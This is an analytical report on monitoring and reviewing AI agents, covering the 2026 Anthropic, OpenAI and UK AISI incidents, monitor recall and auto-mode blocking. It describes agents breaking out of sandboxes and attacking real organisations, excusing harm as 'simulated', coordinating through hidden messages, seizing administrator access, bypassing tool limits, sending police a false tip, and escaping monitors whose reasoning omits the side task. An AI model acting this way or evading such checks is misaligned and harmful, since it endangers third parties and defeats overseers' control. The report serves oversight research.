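Neither company appears to have answered GovAI's requests directly, but both have published some relevant information about coverage. Anthropic gives more detail, but it reports sampling rates without saying how many sessions fall into each group, so outsiders can't calculate the overall share of sessions sampled. Anthropic's test with five attacks also addressed GovAI's second request, on a very small scale.

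According to thezvi, the monitors in the August report did very well, but the filters that cut false positives by a factor of about 185 also lost many true positives. In two tests, they lost most of them. A reduction of that size would turn 10,000 false flags into about 54, few enough for people to read. These are the results GovAI was asking for, and they support its complaint that a monitor's recall alone gives too favourable a picture.

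There is much less information about the human reviewers. In its April report, Anthropic gives no escalation rate and says it did not test the whole process on adversarial transcripts. In August, Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing flags after finding that reviewers of training environments had wrongly dismissed correct ones. That could help, but it isn't a measurement of reviewers' accuracy. OpenAI's 30-minute figure is how quickly a person receives a serious case, not the time since the attack, and it doesn't cover attacks that the monitor misses.

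### Synthetic attacks and real behaviour

GovAI's last recommendation may be the hardest to meet, because nobody has a large collection of real sabotage by AI agents to compare with the tests. Anthropic made some of its synthetic material by having a model without the usual refusals play a misaligned character. Such a model may act more like a villain in a story than like an agent that has drifted into misconduct while trying to finish a task, and its reasoning may make its purpose unusually clear.

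METR (2026) uses a similar substitute in SHUSHCAST, an early test in which an agent tries to do a side task while a monitor expects it to be doing something else. METR treats this as a proxy for sabotage and sandbagging. The proxy resembles them in that the agent has something to hide, but an agent can also do harm by doing its main task badly, which leaves no separate side task to notice.

The available results suggest that recall is lower on real misconduct than on synthetic misconduct, though they are too few to be sure. Anthropic's monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts but only five of the seven real sessions (95% confidence interval about 29% to 96%). Even these seven are a favourable sample, because someone or something had to notice the misconduct before Anthropic could include it. Anthropic's transcript search after the July incidents also missed a set of transcripts in which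 models had internet access.

Synthetic attacks can also make a monitor look worse than it is in practice. METR's tester knew a great deal about the system and was looking for weaknesses, whereas most misbehaving agents so far have just been trying to finish a task. In April, about three quarters of the strategies the tester developed with medium effort failed against Anthropic's newer monitor. Attacks written by a model failed 14 times out of 15, while the best human strategy almost always worked. The relevant figure depends on whether the company is worried about careless agents or a capable one trying to avoid detection.

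UK AISI has set up a team to test whether monitors hold up against agents that try to escape notice. *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes the team's attacks on the internal monitors of leading AI companies. These attacks can establish that a monitor has a weakness, but if the testers fail to get past it, that is weaker evidence that a future model would fail too.

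A company can also look for misconduct that its monitors missed. To check its training monitors and automated behaviour tests, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these without relying on a model's scores, for example at random or by searching for particular words. They did not see many important misses. This is the right kind of check because it uses real behaviour, but tens of hours of reading can rule out only fairly common failures. The transcripts also came from training and testing, where models may behave differently.

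### How much monitors need readable reasoning

An agent's chain of thought can show a monitor a harmful plan that the agent's actions don't reveal. In METR's 2025 experiments, described earlier, the chain of thought mattered most for detecting sandbagging, where the agent may do nothing that looks wrong. METR also argued that year that readable and faithful reasoning is valuable for developing powerful AI safely. It is valuable largely because monitors can read far more of it than people can.

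Monitors may depend less on an agent's reasoning when sabotage requires visible actions. Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor caught 97% of SHADE-Arena attempts by agents that used extended reasoning and 94% of attempts by agents that did not. The two groups of agents may have behaved differently, so the three-point gap doesn't isolate how much the reasoning helped the monitor. But the results suggest that the monitor could find most of these attacks from what the agents did.

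Monitors also did not always need the agent to state its goal openly. Anthropic's other monitor flagged 96% of stealthy SHADE-Arena sessions when given only the chains of thought, and 97% after the researchers removed direct discussion of the side goal. An agent's reasoning can apparently reveal a plan in many ways without stating the plan's purpose.

This is only partly reassuring. In Anthropic's SHADE-Arena tests, Mythos Preview completed its side task unnoticed in about 4–5% of attempts, more than any other model. Other models almost always mentioned the side task in their reasoning, but Mythos Preview's reasoning often mentioned only the main task. In separate experiments, monitors that read agents' reasoning worked significantly better when the agents didn't know they were being monitored. This is a problem for any company that describes its monitoring publicly, because future models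 may learn about it in training.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a machine-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the report found that agents relied on written reasoning for their most complex tasks. All four companies confirmed that their models' design didn't allow long chains of reasoning without writing them out. On mathematics tests, models that could not write out their reasoning were about a year and a half to two years behind those that could.

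That lag protects monitoring only for tasks at the edge of what models can do. If the lag stays the same, models in 2028 may no longer need to write down plans that models in early 2026 have to. UK AISI also found in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor in several respects. Companies can also weaken the evidence, as Anthropic risked doing when it accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought. thezvi worries that any training that uses monitoring results will have some of this effect, even if nobody directly penalises the reasoning.

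One possible replacement is to read a model's internal activity instead of the text it writes. OpenAI and Anthropic are making significant progress on this, and some of their work is now in production. In experiments, small classifiers that read this activity, called probes, performed worse on larger models and harder tasks. Such tools could still be useful as an extra source of flags, especially if they catch sessions in which the written reasoning looks innocent. To show that, a company would have to report how many attacks these tools catch that its other monitors miss.

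### Figures that would let an outsider judge a pipeline

With GovAI's five disclosures, an outsider could roughly estimate how often a pipeline catches an attack. They would need more detailed figures to judge whether the estimate applies to long agent sessions and to misconduct that is hard to see.

| Figure | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Share of sessions monitored, by type of work and level of access | Whether the riskiest agents get the least monitoring |
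| Share of planted attacks that reach a person, by type and session length | Whether a good average hides a kind of attack that rarely gets through |
| Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate, and share of harmless sessions they escalate | Whether reviewers can tell the two apart |
| Number of flags a week before and after filtering, and number of sessions people read | How much the filters have to discard to fit the available reading time |
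| Monitor recall with and without the chain of thought | How much protection would remain if the reasoning became uninformative |
| Median and longest time from attack to discovery, with the number never discovered | Whether people learn of an attack in time to limit the damage |
| Number of attacks in each test, and the date of the last change to the monitor or filters | How precise the figures are and whether they still apply |

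Companies could publish all of these without explaining how to get past a monitor. If a detailed breakdown would reveal where coverage is thin, they could give it to an outside reviewer such as METR and publish only the totals.

The tests would need far more than five transcripts. A company would need to plant roughly 320 attacks to estimate an overall detection rate of about 30% to within five percentage points. At the rates in the invented example, about 160 of them would reach the reviewers. Reviewers who read 50 sessions a week would need just over three weeks to read them all, or they could read about three a week if the company spread the test over a year.

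## What the company-wide log searches of 2026 found and missed

In the summer of 2026, after agents had broken into outside systems or tried to, Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI searched their stored transcripts and logs for other misconduct they had missed. Unlike a company that tests its reviewers by planting attacks in its own records, they did not know how much there was to find. Their searches are the best field evidence so far of what after-the-fact review finds and how late it finds it.

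### Three incidents in a day

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. It stopped all these evaluations the same day, and by July 24 it had found three incidents. The search covered 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

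Each incident began with an exercise that required the model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published the malicious Python package described earlier, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

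The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't know about the attack until it searched its own transcripts.

Reading runs at random would probably not have found these incidents. They involved six runs, about one in every 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had a 4% chance of opening one of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance. Anthropic found them in a day because it searched for one specific sign, internet access where there should have been none.

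### The missed batch and the wider search

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR's independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

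This was a failure to collect the right transcripts, not a misreading of them. Anthropic found the gap by accident, because METR's investigation required a complete set.

The company then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including logs from sub-agents, training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

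The second stage covered 1.9% of the transcripts. If people had read those at ten minutes each, the work would have taken:

- 9.2 million × 10 minutes = 92 million minutes, or about 1.53 million hours
- 1.53 million hours / 2,000 working hours a year = about 767 years for one person
- 1.53 million hours × $50 an hour = about $77 million

The $50 wage is an assumption, and ten minutes is far too little for the longest transcripts. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Reading all 481 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 40,000 years.

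People could not have checked many of Claude's answers either. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts, it would have produced 9,200 false alarms. One person reading them at ten minutes each would have needed about nine months.

The wider search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. The people who designed the search already knew about those incidents. The first scan also looked for signs of internet access, so it would have discarded a session in which an agent sabotaged code without going online.

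Anthropic ran another search that August, this time for models that had escaped from its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs tests. In recent evaluations of unreleased models run with its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited several badly configured sandboxes, but without compromising any outside system.

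### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic found the first three incidents in one day. About six weeks later, it withdrew its first explanation, which had taken the models' talk of a simulation at face value.

The transcripts that Anthropic described in July already contained signs that this explanation was too generous. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued its way back to the idea that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the real organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the correct date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

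By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless. Besides the experiments described earlier, several findings pointed that way:

- When Mythos 5 came across signs of the real internet, it sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.
- In questioning afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers.
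- Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested, weakly, that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

The change also affected how Anthropic saw its newest model. In July, the company had taken some comfort from the research model's decision to stop, which seemed to suggest that more advanced models behave better. But when researchers restarted that session from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. A reviewer can't discover this from a single transcript, which records only one run.

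Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but they probably wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5 unless they left no doubt that the internet was real.

Biased reasoning and recklessness are faults in the models themselves, so Anthropic had to examine how it trained them, and it found no single cause. If the models had only been misinformed, fixing the network settings and correcting the prompts would have been enough. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better, but before every harmful action they wrote, correctly in this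 case, that the environment was simulated.

UK AISI reached a similar view of Mythos 5 after its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's evaluation as a simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

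This is good advice for anyone reviewing transcripts. The agent's stated belief is still useful evidence, since it revealed Opus 4.7's mistaken assumption. But a reviewer should write down what the agent did and what information it had before reading its explanation.

### The false police tip

On July 18, five days before Anthropic began its first search, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

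Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the incident and other cases on October 9. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some cases involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged all the cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact.

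Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

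The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The complaint is fair, even though the tip did no known harm. A spam filter that wasn't designed to detect AI agents happened to stop it. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person during the 72-day delay.

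This case was also harder to find with a log search than the break-ins. The July search covered only cybersecurity evaluations, and this was a web-browsing test in which internet access was normal. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms. A reviewer has to notice that the agent claimed to have witnessed something it could not have seen, which a scan for web addresses or stolen passwords won't reveal.

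The discovery doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in September that the wider search had found nothing else as severe, because the company considers the tip a lesser case. But it shows how much such a statement can leave out, since an incident well below the threshold of a search for break-ins may still matter a great deal to a police department.

In response, Anthropic stopped relying on later review for this risk and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

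### What OpenAI saw before it understood

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem several times before they recognised it. The first note on the agents' message board dates from May 12. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents getting forbidden internet access, in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

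Responders found the board on June 27 but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI later established that by then agents had used a flaw in Artifactory, the internal software store that hosted the board, to give themselves administrator access. The agents kept that access for more than a week. Late on July 4, their heavy use of the store made it stop working.

On July 5, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands on the server. They correctly concluded that someone or something had taken over the store. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and reported the weakness to the store's developer. This was a competent response by the standards of ordinary computer security. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

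Rebuilding the store also happened to erase the message board. The leaders of the response didn't know about the board and had treated the problem as a vulnerable server. They had not asked why agents that should have been working alone were cooperating, or what the agents would do once the server was fixed. On July 8, the agents regained internet access and started a new board by hiding messages in folder names.

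OpenAI had another chance to make the connection after Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown attacker had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether the attack had affected its data.

On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual use of the store's credentials, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face either. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords because of its own break-in, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's software store. Identifying the attacker required records from both companies.

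The delay therefore had little to do with a lack of evidence. The team that saw the message board in May had no reason to treat it as an emergency, and the people repairing the store in July did not know what that team knew. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop an evaluation or allow it to restart. Those rules should help with sightings like the one in May, if the person who sees something odd recognises that the rules apply.

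After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of past training and evaluation runs with AI monitors that read the models' reasoning. It adjusted the monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour it now knew about. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In one older case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program had instead exploited an unknown flaw to copy the original.

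OpenAI also found that many agents had looked for outside help and cheated because they faced tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test the agents were taking, included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Only a comparison of many transcripts could show this pattern.

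On September 16, OpenAI published six more reports of models misbehaving in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The reported cases included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission.

### UK AISI's review

UK AISI found its incident much faster. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests began targeting real people and organisations on July 25. On the morning of July 28, a security alert showed data leaving through the Tor network. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon saw that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

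AISI then reviewed all 122 runs in the test, using automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

The alert had led AISI to a single malicious proposal. In the rest of the records, AISI found that agents had also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents had found and used accounts left behind by earlier ones. Experts could examine the records properly because there were only 122 runs. By the time of the review, people outside AISI had already prevented the worst outcomes. A volunteer maintaining the software project had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it had opened it only in an isolated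 environment.

AISI acknowledges that it caught the activity through general security monitoring after the fact, and that a system monitoring the test itself could have flagged or blocked it sooner. The alert went off because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The institute has also started searching its past transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. It had scanned about 40,000 of them, containing nearly four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At ten minutes per transcript, one person working full time would need more than three years to read them.

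### How long discovery took

Each lag in the table runs from the first known action to the first time someone at the organisation running the agents noticed it. The table lists the cases for which both dates are known at least roughly.

| What happened | Action | Discovery | What led to the discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic was assembling records for METR | About 7 months |
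| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic found in July | April | July 24 | OpenAI's announcement prompted a search | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | Anthropic found it in its test logs | 72 days |
| OpenAI's agents started a message board | May 12 | Late May | An internal team saw an agent using it | About 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents took control of the software store | June 26 | July 5 | The store stopped working | 9 days |
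| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | A security alert on July 19 led to matching passwords | 9 days |
| Agents in AISI's test targeted real people | July 25 | July 28 | A security alert about network traffic | 3 days |

The message board's detection lag is better measured as the 69 days from May 12 to July 20, when responders dismantled the second board and began to understand what the agents had been doing. The two-week figure is misleading because nobody who saw the board in May stopped it.

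Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, then waited about a week to learn who was responsible.

In these cases, problems that caused an outage or set off an alert in a separate security system were found within days, while those that left evidence mainly in transcripts took weeks or months to find. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and the OpenAI attack was so large that someone was likely to notice it quickly. But the pattern makes sense, because whoever is on duty has to respond to an outage, while a transcript can go unread until someone has a reason to open it.

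### Whether the searches show that review works

Supporters of later review can point to several successes. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006 in a day, and the victims it reached hadn't known about them. AISI started with one malicious proposal and ended with 19 actions. OpenAI traced a confusing attack to its origins in training. All of these findings required saved transcripts, and a live monitor that only blocked each action would have revealed less about the causes.

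On a less favourable reading, review worked only after someone had learned what to look for. Anthropic had held the April transcripts for about three months and searched them only because OpenAI had announced an incident. OpenAI's monitors got better at detecting this behaviour after investigators gave them a description of it. AISI read its runs closely after the network alert had indicated a problem.

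Some of that delay came from a lack of effort, which companies can fix. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its testing partner could have examined transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. A routine check for internet access in supposedly sealed environments would have taken little work and might have caught the January incident within days.

Lack of effort doesn't explain everything, though. Someone still had to think of that check, and before July neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the environments were open to the internet. A general search for bad behaviour might not have been enough, since Anthropic found that its newer offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they treated the model's talk of a simulation as true.

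The police tip is the best evidence on the other side. The police didn't know about it, so they couldn't have alerted Anthropic by complaining, and it looked very different from a break-in. However, the summer's incidents had already made Anthropic examine its records much more closely, and finding the tip still took 72 days.

On this evidence, a company can reasonably expect a search to find more examples of conspicuous misconduct that it already understands, but it has much less reason to expect routine review to find the first example of a new kind before harm is done. The searches provide almost no evidence about subtle sabotage, because the break-ins left obvious traces such as real web addresses and stolen passwords, and Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents it investigated.

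### The cases nobody has found

Every lag in the table comes from a case that someone has discovered, so short lags are overrepresented. If an agent did something in September 2026 that will take as long to find as the January incident did, nobody will know about it until about April 2027. An average of the known lags would leave out that case and understate how long discovery takes.

No one can calculate how many cases the searches missed, either. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. The fewer marked fish in the second catch, the higher the estimate. In the same way, if two independent searches of a company's logs found ten and eight incidents, with five in common, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 5, or 16. The searches would have found 13 different incidents, so about three would still be missing.

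Applied to Anthropic's searches, this method suggests that no incidents were missed. The first search found three incidents and the wider one found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3, or the four already known. But the method works only if the searches are independent and every incident has a similar chance of being found. Anthropic's searches both looked for internet access and relied on AI to read the transcripts, and the second began after the company knew about all four incidents. Both would probably have missed an incident that left no sign of internet access, however many times Anthropic repeated them.

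## Whether to review afterwards or intervene while the agent works

The log searches of 2026 could find only harm that had already happened. Live intervention can prevent harm, but it means deciding quickly, often from only part of the record. In the payment example, a live check might well have stopped the agent from pasting a customer's address into a public website. It probably would not have caught the disabled test, because the checks that Anthropic and OpenAI provide with their coding agents skip most edits to the user's own project.

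### Ways to step in

The simplest live intervention is an approval request, in which the agent pauses before running a command and the user allows or refuses it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began switching most individual and team accounts to automatic blocking, which it calls auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, since the user can review such edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and starting sub-agents, go to a second model, which decides whether to allow them. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations,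 so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer route. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, each of which led to about one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. At a 0.4% error rate, a long session would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 harmless calls.

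The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted (95% interval about 9% to 30%), compared with 5.7% of synthetic attempts to steal data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

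OpenAI's auto-review works on a similar principle. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the agent's sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

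A company can also let the agent continue and alert someone. OpenAI does this, with a 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm. Eventually, OpenAI wants severe alerts to shut the agent down without waiting for a person.

A person can also watch the agent and steer it while it works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. They mostly gave them small tasks and checked the results, and some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent midway didn't work well. One developer found that the agent never got back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The interviews are from summer 2025, and newer agents may respond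 better to correction.

| Check | What it can take into account | When it acts | Cost of a false alarm | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request | One action, plus what the user remembers of the session | Before the action | The agent waits | All harm from that action |
| Automatic block | Part or all of the session so far | Before the action | Usually one retry | All harm from that action |
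| Alert with a deadline | The session so far | Minutes to about an hour later | A pause in the work | Harm that continues or comes later |
| A person steering | Whatever the person is watching | Seconds to minutes later | Lost work, perhaps a restart | Harm that continues or comes later |
| Review after the event | The whole session and its consequences | Days to months later | A reviewer's time | Harm that is still going on, and repeats |

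Steering takes the most human time, because someone has to watch for as long as the agent works. Choi's 25-hour coding run would have needed just over three eight-hour shifts. Reviewing afterwards can still take longer than reading the result once. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed understood the agents' code less well than their own. Whenever they asked for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

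Blocking is the best of these options when it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. It also stopped an agent from deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. By contrast, when Mythos Preview deleted jobs on a cluster, Anthropic's offline monitor flagged the deletion only after the jobs were gone, and the flag never reached a researcher.

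### Approval fatigue

Approval requests protect people only if people read them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Careful users could also approve that many, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval, so they are willing to refuse things. The rates may differ because plans need correcting more often than commands do.

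Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was false, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

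The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, which makes its product more convenient. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they could hardly explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

Many users also turn off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users who had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since an agent can do almost anything in a Python program, that rule removes most of the protection. A live check that interrupts too often can therefore leave a company with less protection than a milder check that people keep on.

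Users who let an agent work without approving each step may still be supervising it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users now watch for moments when they need to step in, instead of approving each step.

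That is plausible for short turns, and the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. People who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention to whether the work is going well, but they could still miss a harmful action that moves the work forward.

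People are less involved in complex tasks, where they might be needed most. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. If a company could reliably identify those actions in advance and asked for approval only for them, it would interrupt people about eight times per 1,000 actions.

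### Weighing immediate harm against delay

Whether blocking or later review leaves less harm depends on how much of the harm happens at once. A simple model uses these quantities for a bad session:

- *i* is the immediate harm that nobody can undo.
- *r* is the further harm done each day until someone stops it.
- *H* is the number of days the harm would continue if nobody detected it.
- *p* is the share of bad sessions that later review catches, and *T* is how many days it takes.
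- *q* is the share that live blocking stops before any harm is done.

Review can't prevent the immediate harm. It ends the daily harm after *T* days if it catches the session, and otherwise the harm runs for all *H* days. Blocking prevents everything in the sessions it stops and nothing in the rest. The average harm left per bad session is:

- Review: *i* + *r*[*pT* + (1 − *p*)*H*]
- Blocking: (1 − *q*)(*i* + *rH*), plus the cost of false stops

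Suppose a bad session does *i* units of harm immediately and would then do 1 unit a day for 100 days. Review catches 80% of bad sessions after ten days, and blocking stops 60% before they do any harm. With review, the average harm per bad session is *i* + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 100), or *i* + 28. With blocking, it is 0.4 × (*i* + 100), not counting false stops.

| Immediate harm (*i*) | Review only | Blocking only | Both, if their misses are independent |
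|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 28 = 28 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 |
| 20 | 20 + 28 = 48 | 0.4 × 120 = 48 | 0.4 × 48 = 19.2 |
| 60 | 60 + 28 = 88 | 0.4 × 160 = 64 | 0.4 × 88 = 35.2 |

The disabled test belongs near the top of the table because it does no damage until it misses a fault, while the customer's address on a public website goes near the bottom.

False stops can cancel the advantage of blocking. When the immediate harm is 60 units, blocking leaves 24 fewer units of harm per bad session than review does. If one session in 1,000 is bad, there are 999 harmless sessions for each bad one, so blocking loses its advantage once false stops add more than about 0.024 units of harm per harmless session. A full comparison would also count reviewers' time.

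The result also depends heavily on the lag. Even with no immediate harm, review does better than blocking in this example only if it takes less than 25 days, and several of the 2026 discoveries took longer. Raising recall from 80% to 90% would save 9 units, slightly more than the 8 saved by cutting the lag from ten days to zero.

Recall in this formula must be the share of bad sessions that get through every stage of the review pipeline and lead to action. At the 30% overall rate in the earlier invented example, review would leave *i* + 73, and blocking would do better at any level of immediate harm unless false stops caused large losses. An automatic block has fewer stages because it takes effect without anyone having to read a flag.

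The last column of the table is based on review catching 80% of the sessions that blocking missed, the same rate as for bad sessions in general. This may be too optimistic, because a session that is hard for one check may be hard for the other. Review misses 20% of all bad sessions. If all of those are among the 40% that blocking misses, review catches only half of what gets past the block. At an immediate harm of 20, the two together would then leave 0.4 × (20 + 5 + 50) = 30 units instead of 19.2, which is still much better than the 48 left by either one on its own.

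Anthropic's experiment with the testers suggests how much two checks can overlap. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Together, the two checks would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Both checks were applied live to the same command. A later reviewer sees more of the session and might catch more of what auto mode misses.

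### Anthropic's test on its own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic ran several of its monitors, both live and offline, on the records of the first three break-ins it had found that summer. Its new live blocking monitors caught the misconduct reliably. Auto mode would have stopped two of the three break-ins, and the offline monitor would also have flagged two, but not the same two.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
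|---|---|---|
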